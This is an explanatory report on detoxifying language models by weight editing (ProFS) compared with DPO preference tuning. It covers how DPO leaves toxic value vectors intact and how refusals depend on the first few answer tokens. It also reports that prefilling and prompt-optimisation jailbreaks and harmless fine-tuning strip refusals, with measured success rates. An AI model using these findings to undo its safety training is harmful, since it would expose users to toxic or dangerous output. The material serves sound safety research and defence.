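# Model editing as an alternative to preference tuning for aligning language models, and how well it resists jailbreaks

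## Two ways to change how a language model behaves

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, so it can reproduce most of what such text contains, including insults and slurs. Alignment means bringing the model's behaviour closer to what people want while keeping its fluency and knowledge.

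Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further. In preference tuning, they collect pairs of texts for the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust the model's weights by gradient descent, in many small steps, until the model favours the better texts. Model editing, which is less common, computes a targeted change to the weights, often from a modest number of examples, and applies it once. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods directly on toxic language. A later essay on that work, published under the same title (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025), describes two research communities that seldom test their methods against each other. It also says that jailbreaks, inputs that an attacker builds to make a model comply with a request its training taught it to refuse, often succeed even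 against heavily tuned models. Two open questions are therefore whether editing can replace preference tuning and whether edited models resist jailbreaks any better.

### What a layer adds to an embedding

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer represents each token as an embedding, a vector of d numbers. In GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that much of the toxicity research uses, d is 1,024. A stack of layers then updates the embedding by addition. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each position separately:

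x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the embedding with an output vector e_t for each token t in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Each block only adds to the embedding, so we can examine what each one contributed.

The feed-forward block consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a memory. The first matrix holds keys k_1, k_2 and so on, and the second, the MLP value matrix, holds one value vector v_i for each key. Leaving out the constant bias terms, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in its version of the formula, the block computes a weighted sum:

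MLP(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n, with m_i = f(x · k_i)

The dot product x · k_i is large when the input matches the key, so the coefficient m_i measures the match and sets how much of v_i the block adds to the embedding. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 key-value pairs in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in all.

To test the account, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that most activated each key. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to phrases ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. But a single memory rarely determines a layer's output on its own. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least roughly 68% of cases the layer's top predicted token differed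 from the top token of every one of its value vectors.

### Reading a vector as a list of tokens

A value vector is a list of about a thousand numbers, which is hard for a human to interpret directly. But it is in the same space as the output vectors, so we can interpret it by its effect on each token. Adding m_i v_i to the embedding multiplies the unnormalised probability of token t by exp(m_i × e_t · v_i). The score e_t · v_i is fixed, and only the coefficient m_i depends on the input. If the coefficient is 0.5, a token with a score of 2 has its unnormalised probability multiplied by e, about 2.7, and a token with a score of −2 has it divided by e. A coefficient of zero has no effect. Sorting the vocabulary by score therefore shows which tokens the vector promotes when its key responds.

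Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, read one GPT-2 vector this way and got the words "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched GPT-2 medium for toxic vectors. They found one that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and others that promote slurs and obscenities.

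Token lists give only limited evidence of what a value vector encodes, and they are more reliable in the upper layers. Annotators in the 2022 study could link only 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to any concept, compared with 16% for random vectors, though Geva and colleagues think this is an undercount because the annotators judged words without context. The 2020 study found almost no agreement between keys and token lists in the lowest ten of its model's sixteen layers, perhaps because those layers do not share a space with the output vectors. Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. When the 2022 team raised the weights of 10 value vectors in GPT-2, the toxicity of its output fell by almost half.

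### Direct preference optimisation

Preference tuning used to need two stages. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: maximise the expected reward r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x, minus β times a measure of distance from a reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). That problem has an exact solution,

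π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can cheaply compute Z(x), which sums over all possible answers. It does not matter, because the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same in both and cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

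L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the better text and y_l is the worse one (w for winning, l for losing). π_θ gives probabilities under the model in training, whose weights are θ. π_ref gives probabilities under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Training minimises the average of L over all the pairs.

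In an example with invented probabilities, the reference model gives the acceptable text a probability of 0.02 and the toxic text 0.04. Before the first training step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some steps later, the model being trained gives the acceptable text 0.03 and the toxic text 0.01. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.25, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −1.386, a difference of 1.792. With β = 0.1, the value Uppaal and colleagues used, the loss is −log σ(0.179) = 0.608. With β = 1, it would be −log σ(1.792) = 0.154.

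The example shows how the reference model and β act as safeguards. Because of the reference model, the loss depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point. The model began by favouring the toxic text two to one, and only the change from there counts. β sets how large a change is needed to reach a given loss. The odds between the two texts have shifted by a factor of 6, which gives a low loss of 0.154 when β = 1. With β = 0.1, reaching the same loss would take a shift by a factor of about 60 million. The model can therefore move further from the reference when β is small. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model limits drift implicitly, with no separate penalty term.

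Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Full tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory for large models. Many researchers instead use low-rank adapters (LoRA), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*. This technique freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. Their shared inner dimension r caps the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which it can alter the layer's output. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-64 adapters have about 524,000,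 or 3% as many. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Once BA is added to W after training, the model runs exactly as fast as before. Uppaal and colleagues used rank-64 adapters to run DPO on their larger models.

### Three kinds of edit

Editing and tuning can both make a low-rank change to a weight matrix, but they differ in where that change comes from.

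One kind of edit, a projection edit, removes a direction from the model's value vectors. Let u be a vector of length 1 that carries unwanted content. The edit replaces each value vector v_i with v_i − (u · v_i)u, which has no component along u. For example, with u = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). To remove several perpendicular directions, the edit subtracts the component along each one. This is equivalent to multiplying the value matrix by I − P, where P projects onto the subspace the directions span. ProFS, by Uppaal and colleagues, is a projection edit.

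Another kind of edit writes a new response for chosen inputs. The best-known method is ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to change facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps. ROME takes as its key k the vector that enters the value matrix W when the model reads the subject of the fact ("key" has a slightly different meaning here, the whole list of coefficients m_i). It then searches for an output v that changes the model's answer from, say, France to England, and adds a rank-one matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The simplest such matrix is (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k · k), which has no effect on inputs perpendicular to k. According to the 2022 paper, ROME changes only one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle"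 need separate edits. Later work uses related edits to make the new response a refusal.

Activation steering shifts a model's embeddings as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of a toxic vector from GPT-2 medium's last-layer embedding at every step. With their best vector, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. This kind of steering shifts every embedding by the same amount, even those with no toxic component, whereas a projection removes only the toxic component that is present. Steering also needs extra code whenever the model runs, while a model with edited weights can replace the original without code changes.

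Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as model editing. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on making many edits in sequence, defines an edit as a change after which the model gives the new answer to the chosen prompt and its paraphrases, and its old answer to unrelated prompts. This definition fits ROME well, but a projection edit has no list of prompts to which it applies. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) excludes retrieval-style methods that do not modify parameters, while Uppaal and colleagues include changes to weights or activations, provided they involve no gradient-based learning. A strict reading of that condition would exclude ROME, which finds v by gradient descent. In this report, model editing means a computed change to the weights and does not include steering.

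### The assumption that concepts are directions

Projection and steering both rely on the assumption that toxicity lies along one or a few directions in embedding space, a case of the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known illustration of the hypothesis predates transformers. In some word embeddings, king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman, suggesting that a consistent direction represents gender. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats the hypothesis as the theoretical basis of steering.

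Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false; for example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is true of many features, but it can't be used to predict whether another feature, or a feature in another model, is linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity can only be tested once one specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. They give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers identified a piece's colour from the network's embeddings with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy.

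The evidence on toxicity is encouraging. The survey lists detoxification among the successes of steering, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. Model editing requires only that toxicity be close to linear in the edited layers, not that the strong hypothesis hold, but this near-linearity still has to be checked for each model.

### Toxicity as the test case, and how researchers measure it

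Toxicity suits this research because, according to Uppaal and colleagues, the signal is easy to spot and software can grade the output. It shows up in individual words, so a reader can recognize it in a list of tokens. Untreated models also produce it often. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from 100,000 web sentences, drawn equally from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half to make a prompt and a continuation. In 25 attempts at each prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts and 88% of toxic ones. Most editing papers use a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that lead language models to produce extremely toxic text.

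Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic, and their own judgements agreed with the classifier on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the classifier, retrained without notice, labelled 49% fewer RealToxicityPrompts prompts as toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs only until 31 December 2026, after which nobody can repeat the older measurements. The main open substitute, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so shares its notion of toxicity, including a tendency to mark profanity as toxic whatever the intent.

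A model that outputs only full stops would score perfectly on toxicity, so researchers also measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of ordinary text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better, and a rise after an edit signals damage. Researchers also test larger models on question answering and reasoning. All these scores are comparable only within a study. For example, Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 21.7 for the unedited GPT-2 medium, while Uppaal and colleagues report 29.7 for the same model, both on WikiText-2 text.

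The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. The rate depends on the attack and on the person or program that judges whether an answer complied.

A model can score well on toxicity and still be easy to jailbreak. Toxicity scores measure wording, so polite instructions for a crime would score low, while an abusive refusal would score high even though the model had resisted. The prompts also differ. RealToxicityPrompts is a fixed set of half-sentences from the web, and an average over it describes ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for one phrasing that works and, in an adaptive attack, generates it against the defended model itself. GPT-2 medium was also never trained to refuse, so it has no refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to bypass. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study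 Perspective, and they consider the most problematic practice to be framing a question as one of safety or hate speech, then answering it with a toxicity score without mentioning that the two are different.

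## What preference tuning changes inside a model and what it leaves there

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities that a model assigns to a preferred text and a rejected one. Any weight change that raises the preferred text's probability relative to the other's lowers the loss, whether it destroys the model's ability to write toxic text or only makes such text less likely on prompts like those in training. Tests on ordinary prompts may not show which of these has happened. To judge a tuned model, a developer therefore has to compare its weights and embeddings with those of the untuned model and repeat the output tests in conditions that the training pairs did not cover.

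### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

The debate over what DPO does inside a model began with Lee and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 medium before and after tuning. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores an embedding by its dot product with one learned vector, to tell toxic comments from acceptable ones. They trained it on 90% of the 561,808 comments in a Jigsaw dataset, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. They then used the learned vector as a toxic direction and looked for the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way).

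The probe also helped create preference pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote one continuation normally and another while a steering technique called PPLM pushed its activations towards whatever the probe scored as toxic. This produced 24,576 pairs, and training used about 6,000 of them before the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. Average toxicity on the challenge prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.34.

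Preference tuning hardly changed the weights. Every parameter matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors and their keys were practically the same as before. However, the coefficients on the toxic vectors fell because the embeddings now tended to lie outside the regions that activate the toxic keys.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the shift, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's non-linear function gives an inactive key a small negative coefficient instead of zero. For example, if a key has a coefficient of −0.1 and its value vector changes by −0.02 along some direction, the block's output changes by +0.002 along that direction. One such contribution is negligible, but thousands of them can move an embedding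 out of a toxic region.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic content rather than removing it, and supported this by restoring the model's toxicity to about its original level without retraining it. They suspect the cause is DPO's pull towards the reference model, since many small changes can satisfy the loss while leaving most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. They also asked whether a better method could eliminate the toxic regions, and editing is one candidate.

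### How much the toxic neurons explain

Observing that the toxic vectors' coefficients fall does not show how much of the improvement the fall causes. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) measured this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They used activation patching, setting the coefficients of chosen neurons (each a key with its value vector) in the untuned model to their average values after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged. If those neurons accounted for all of DPO's effect, patching them would lower toxicity as much as DPO did.

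Patching toxic neurons reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 medium, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210 as scored by Detoxify, while patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxic probe reduced it only to 0.465, which is 24% of DPO's reduction. In Gemma-2-2B the share was 2.5%. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, had put the contribution of toxic neurons at 31.8%.

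To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity, m_i (v_i · u), where m_i is its coefficient, v_i its value vector and u the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The contribution can fall in four ways, because the value vector can point along u or against it and the coefficient can start positive or negative. DPO lowered the coefficients of vectors that point along u and raised the coefficients of vectors that point against it (which Yang and colleagues call anti-toxic). Lee and colleagues' account covers only neurons that point along u and start with a positive coefficient. These make up 7% of the neurons that moved away from toxicity in GPT-2 medium and 25% in Llama-3.1-8B.

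The table gives the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that patching reproduced. The last column is calculated from the toxicity scores that Yang and colleagues report. A figure above 100% means that patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after DPO | Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Patching all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
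| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |

Some overshoot in the last column is to be expected, because the four groups together contain every neuron that DPO moved away from toxicity, between 52% and 58% of the total, and patching leaves out the others, which DPO moved towards it. The thin spread of the effect is more informative. Roughly half the neurons push away from toxicity and half towards it, with a modest net reduction.

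The small percentages in the fourth column show that DPO did little with the neurons that have toxic vectors, not that those vectors are unimportant. Patching doesn't measure how much toxicity these neurons can produce, or what would happen if someone deleted their toxic content. The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

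The correction changes the explanation of how DPO works, but not the earlier conclusion that it doesn't remove harmful capabilities. In all four models, the value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back, but they did not test this.

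### Five other preference algorithms

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with five alternatives on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods. SimPO resembles DPO without the reference model, ORPO adds a preference penalty to ordinary supervised training, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. The training data covered general answer quality, not toxicity. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to identify the better of two answers from the difference between their embeddings.

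KTO and GRPO made the two answers easier to separate than before tuning, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3. Sinha and colleagues link the DPO result to a rotation of features that the tuned and untuned models share, and the ORPO result to a weakening of those features.

These internal differences do not closely match differences in behaviour. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality scored out of 10, DPO raised Llama's average from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39, although the preference signal had become less distinct in both. ORPO reduced Llama's score to 2.12, a drop so severe that the changes inside the model may reflect one failed training run more than the algorithm. Probes also show only what information a classifier can extract from an embedding, and Sinha and colleagues did not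 intervene on the models to test whether they use that information. Their adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the study does not directly test the account by Yang and colleagues. It does suggest that findings about DPO may not apply to preference tuning in general.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

A similar pattern appears along the length of answers from chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase,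 depending on the phrase. The base model has already learned from web text how a refusal continues, so safety training needs to supply little more than the beginning.

To test for this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the chat model and the base model the same harmful answers and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart their next-token predictions were at each position. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts its continuation much as the base model does.

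The loss permits this because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) × π(y_2|x, y_1) × π(y_3|x, y_1, y_2) × …

Bringing the first factor close to zero makes the whole harmful answer improbable, even if every later factor stays at 1. DPO uses only the product, so its loss does not depend on where in the text the change occurs.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that gradient descent also favours the early positions, in both supervised training and DPO. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability p, the gradient on that token's score is 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.99. If a word near the end already has a probability of 0.95, the gradient is 0.05, and the example teaches the model almost nothing at that point. Their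 proof assumes that late tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so the late signal should weaken in practice but not vanish.

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the training with "safety recovery examples". They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases the refusal followed the request directly, and in the other half it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so that the model learned to stop partway and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness.

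The fine-tuned model's predictions now differed from the base model's well beyond the opening of the answer. The success rate of attacks that fix the first five tokens of the answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of attacks that fix 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Large gains on these tests are unsurprising because they closely resemble the new training data. An attack that optimises the wording of the prompt resembles that data much less, and its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate against a fixed competitor on harmless instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

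Shallow training is therefore common but avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety with automatically checkable rewards, found that the trained models diverged strongly from the base model throughout answers to safety prompts but little on general prompts. High divergence shows only that predictions have changed, so robustness must be tested separately. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear probe could detect harmful content more clearly as an answer went on, provided it read the embeddings at inserted tokens of the kind that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. This suggests that models already carry a signal of harmfulness that deeper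 training could build on.

### Safety after later fine-tuning

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune released chat models for their own purposes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusals when the new data are harmless. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as released and after extra supervised training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples.

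Llama as released answered 6% of the HEx-PHI requests before fine-tuning and 75% after. The versions with extra refusal training both started at 0%. After fine-tuning, the one trained on 256 refusals answered 86% and the one trained on 10,000 answered 60%. Qwen's results were between 64% and 72%. Choosing the 100 examples to conflict as little as possible with safety training helped somewhat, but the fine-tuned Llama models still answered more than half the requests.

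General ability suffered less, as Guo and colleagues stress, but Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, still fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the fine-tuning was not gentle. With low-rank adapters, the MMLU score stayed at 68.2%, and the released Llama model answered only 2.4% of the harmful requests. This protection faded with more data, and after 5,000 examples the same model with adapters answered 45%.

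The internal signal for refusal seems to survive the fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues read the intermediate embeddings as token lists, refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but compliance words gained more. Training on just 10 safety examples then brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%. They also copied the last layer's embedding from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which recovered 96.9% of its original preference for refusal words. This second result is weak evidence because almost nothing happens between the last layer and the choice of a token, so the copied embedding was bound to bring the safe model's choice with it. The quick recovery from retraining is better evidence, although the researchers checked for side effects with multiple-choice exams, which don't test whether the repaired model also refuses harmless requests.

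If safety sits mainly in the first tokens, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that resembles DPO's but works token by token. It multiplies the ordinary training gradient at position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t × log[π_aligned/π_θ])

where the two probabilities are those that the original safe model and the model in training give to the target token. At the start they are equal and w_t is 1. Suppose training has made the token e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was in the safe model. With β_t = 2, the value used for tokens 2 to 5, the weight falls to 0.24 and further change slows down. With β_t = 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, it is still 0.95.

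In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning on a dialogue-summarising task raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the constrained version kept it to 3.2% with nearly the same summarising score. When the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful, the share was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constrained version. The constrained version did somewhat worse on school mathematics, with 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%. The method suits a company that runs fine-tuning as a service and controls the loss function. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without the constraint, so a developer who plans to release them should test the model again after a small, harmless fine-tune.

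### Training metrics that improve while behaviour stays the same

DPO software usually reports two numbers during training, the margin and the accuracy. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, which is the quantity inside σ in the loss. The accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a case where both numbers looked excellent but the model's behaviour did not change at all.

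Manacá, a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, complied with harmful requests after instruction training. Its developers tried DPO three times across two generations of the model. The first attempt used pairs from an existing dataset and the third used about 28,400 pairs made by others, and neither made the model safer. In the second, they paired refusals with the harmful answers the model itself had given. After 153 steps with β = 0.1, the margin was 1.03 and the accuracy was close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

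The formula shows how this can happen. Dividing the margin by β gives 10.3, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer had risen by a factor of e^10.3, or about 30,000, relative to the reference model. If the reference model made the harmful answer a million times likelier than the refusal, the tuned model would still make it more than 30 times likelier. The accuracy is also relative to the reference model. It counts every pair on which tuning has shifted the odds towards the better text, even if the worse text is still likelier. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows formally that where the reference model gives the better answer a lower probability than the worse one, DPO can reach a low loss with a model that still does so.

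Menezes and colleagues add that the metrics score complete texts supplied to the model, but in use the model must choose the first token itself. If tuning raises the probability of "I" as the start of "I cannot" from 0.0001 to 0.3, while the first word of a compliant answer stays at 0.6, the log-probability of the refusal rises by 8. That is a large gain, but a model that always picks the most likely token will still comply.

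Measuring the preferred response's probability separately from the margin helps up to a point. Across 16 DPO runs on tool-using agents, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) found that the margin could be high even when the correct response had become less likely, because the wrong response's probability had fallen further. Whether the correct response had become likelier than under the reference model was a better guide to which version to keep. But in the Manacá run, the preferred response became about 5,000 times likelier and the model still did not refuse, so measurements on the training pairs cannot replace a test in which the model writes its own answers.

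### Testing what the model writes

Menezes and colleagues eventually got a safe model through supervised training with refusals as the target text. Their records are also useful for deciding how many requests to include in a refusal test. If a model refuses 0 of 16 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. They tested the final model on 218 harmful requests, and it refused 97.2% of them (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%).

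The test also needs harmless requests to catch over-refusal. In a small trial, an earlier version of Manacá refused all 16 harmful requests but also half of the 34 harmless ones. General instructions made up only about 11% of its safety-training mix, and raising that share to roughly half fixed most of the over-refusal. The final model refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. Prompt format matters too. On an intermediate version, switching from the training format to those of other chat models cut the average probability of the generated tokens from 0.66 to 0.35 and sent answers far off topic, so a test in the wrong format would have measured the effect of the format more than the model's safety.

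Automatic grading needs a human check. The team's software flagged six of the 218 answers as failures to refuse, but when the researchers read them, they found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was a real failure. On a separate chat benchmark, the language model used as a judge declined to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The averages silently left those questions out, and eight earlier reports from the project had the same omission.

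## Removing toxicity by editing the weights, step by step

A projection edit directly changes the toxic value vectors that DPO leaves almost unchanged. ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) does this with a few hundred preference pairs, one matrix factorisation per layer and one multiplication. With 500 pairs and GPT-2 medium, the computation took 16 seconds on one graphics card. An early version of the paper, *DeTox* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), gave the method a different name.

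### From pairs of texts to a matrix of differences

Uppaal and colleagues used the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made, each with an acceptable and a toxic continuation of the same prompt. The unedited model reads both texts. At each layer, the method records the embedding at the last token, because only there has attention had access to the whole text. This gives two vectors of d numbers per pair, x_ok and x_tox. With N pairs, stacking the vectors as rows gives two N by d matrices, X_ok and X_tox, and the method subtracts one from the other:

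T_0 = X_tox − X_ok

For GPT-2 medium and 500 pairs, each layer has its own T_0 matrix with 500 rows and 1,024 columns. Subtracting one embedding in each pair from the other cancels whatever they share, including much of the effect of the common prompt.

The pairs also differ in ways that have nothing to do with toxicity. In one sample that Uppaal and colleagues print, the acceptable text is about netball associations adopting a policy on investigations, and the "toxic" text, which contains no abuse, is about the same associations cancelling a tournament. The remaining steps try to separate the differences in toxicity from the other differences.

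### Protecting common words

The average of the acceptable embeddings, μ, turns out to represent the most frequent tokens. Read as a list of tokens in layer 14 of GPT-2, it gives a comma, "and", "the", a hyphen and "in". A model that loses this direction loses its grip on basic grammar, so ProFS removes the component along μ from every row of T_0 before looking for toxic directions:

P_μ = μμᵀ/(μ · μ)

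T = T_0(I − P_μ)

Every row of T is now perpendicular to μ, and so is every direction that the next step extracts from those rows. The edit therefore leaves each value vector's component along μ unchanged, but it may change components along other directions.

Uppaal and colleagues call this step centring, but it differs from ordinary statistical centring, which subtracts the average row from every row. Doing that here would remove the average difference between toxic and acceptable text, which is a large part of what the method is meant to find. The algorithm in the paper uses the mean of the acceptable embeddings as μ, and an implementation should too, although their later essay describes μ as the mean of the differences.

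### Finding the toxic directions and removing them

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises the centred matrix as T = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, in order of strength. The first, v_1, is the direction that maximises the sum of the squared dot products with the rows of T. The second maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to v_1, and so on. Squaring discards the sign, so a pair with its two labels swapped contributes just as much to the result. ProFS keeps the first k directions and builds the projection onto the subspace they span:

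P = v_1v_1ᵀ + v_2v_2ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ

It then multiplies the layer's MLP value matrix by what remains:

W_edited = (I − P)W

The columns of W are the value vectors, and the edit removes their components along v_1 to v_k. No other matrix changes. The method calculates a separate P for each layer and repeats the edit from a chosen starting layer to the last.

Two details of notation can cause mistakes in an implementation. The paper's formula for the edit labels the matrix K, the letter it uses elsewhere for keys. This must be a slip, because P is d by d, and the key matrix as the paper defines it has the wrong shape for the product. Some researchers also store value vectors as rows, as Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) do for GPT-2's feed-forward block in *Projecting Out the Malice*. The equivalent edit is then W(I − P).

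The edit worked as intended if PW_edited is zero up to rounding error and μᵀW_edited equals μᵀW. If the second condition fails, the error is usually in the centring step.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only three coordinates. The first encodes common words, the second toxicity, and the third the topic. Two acceptable texts have embeddings (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), and their toxic counterparts have (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, −1).

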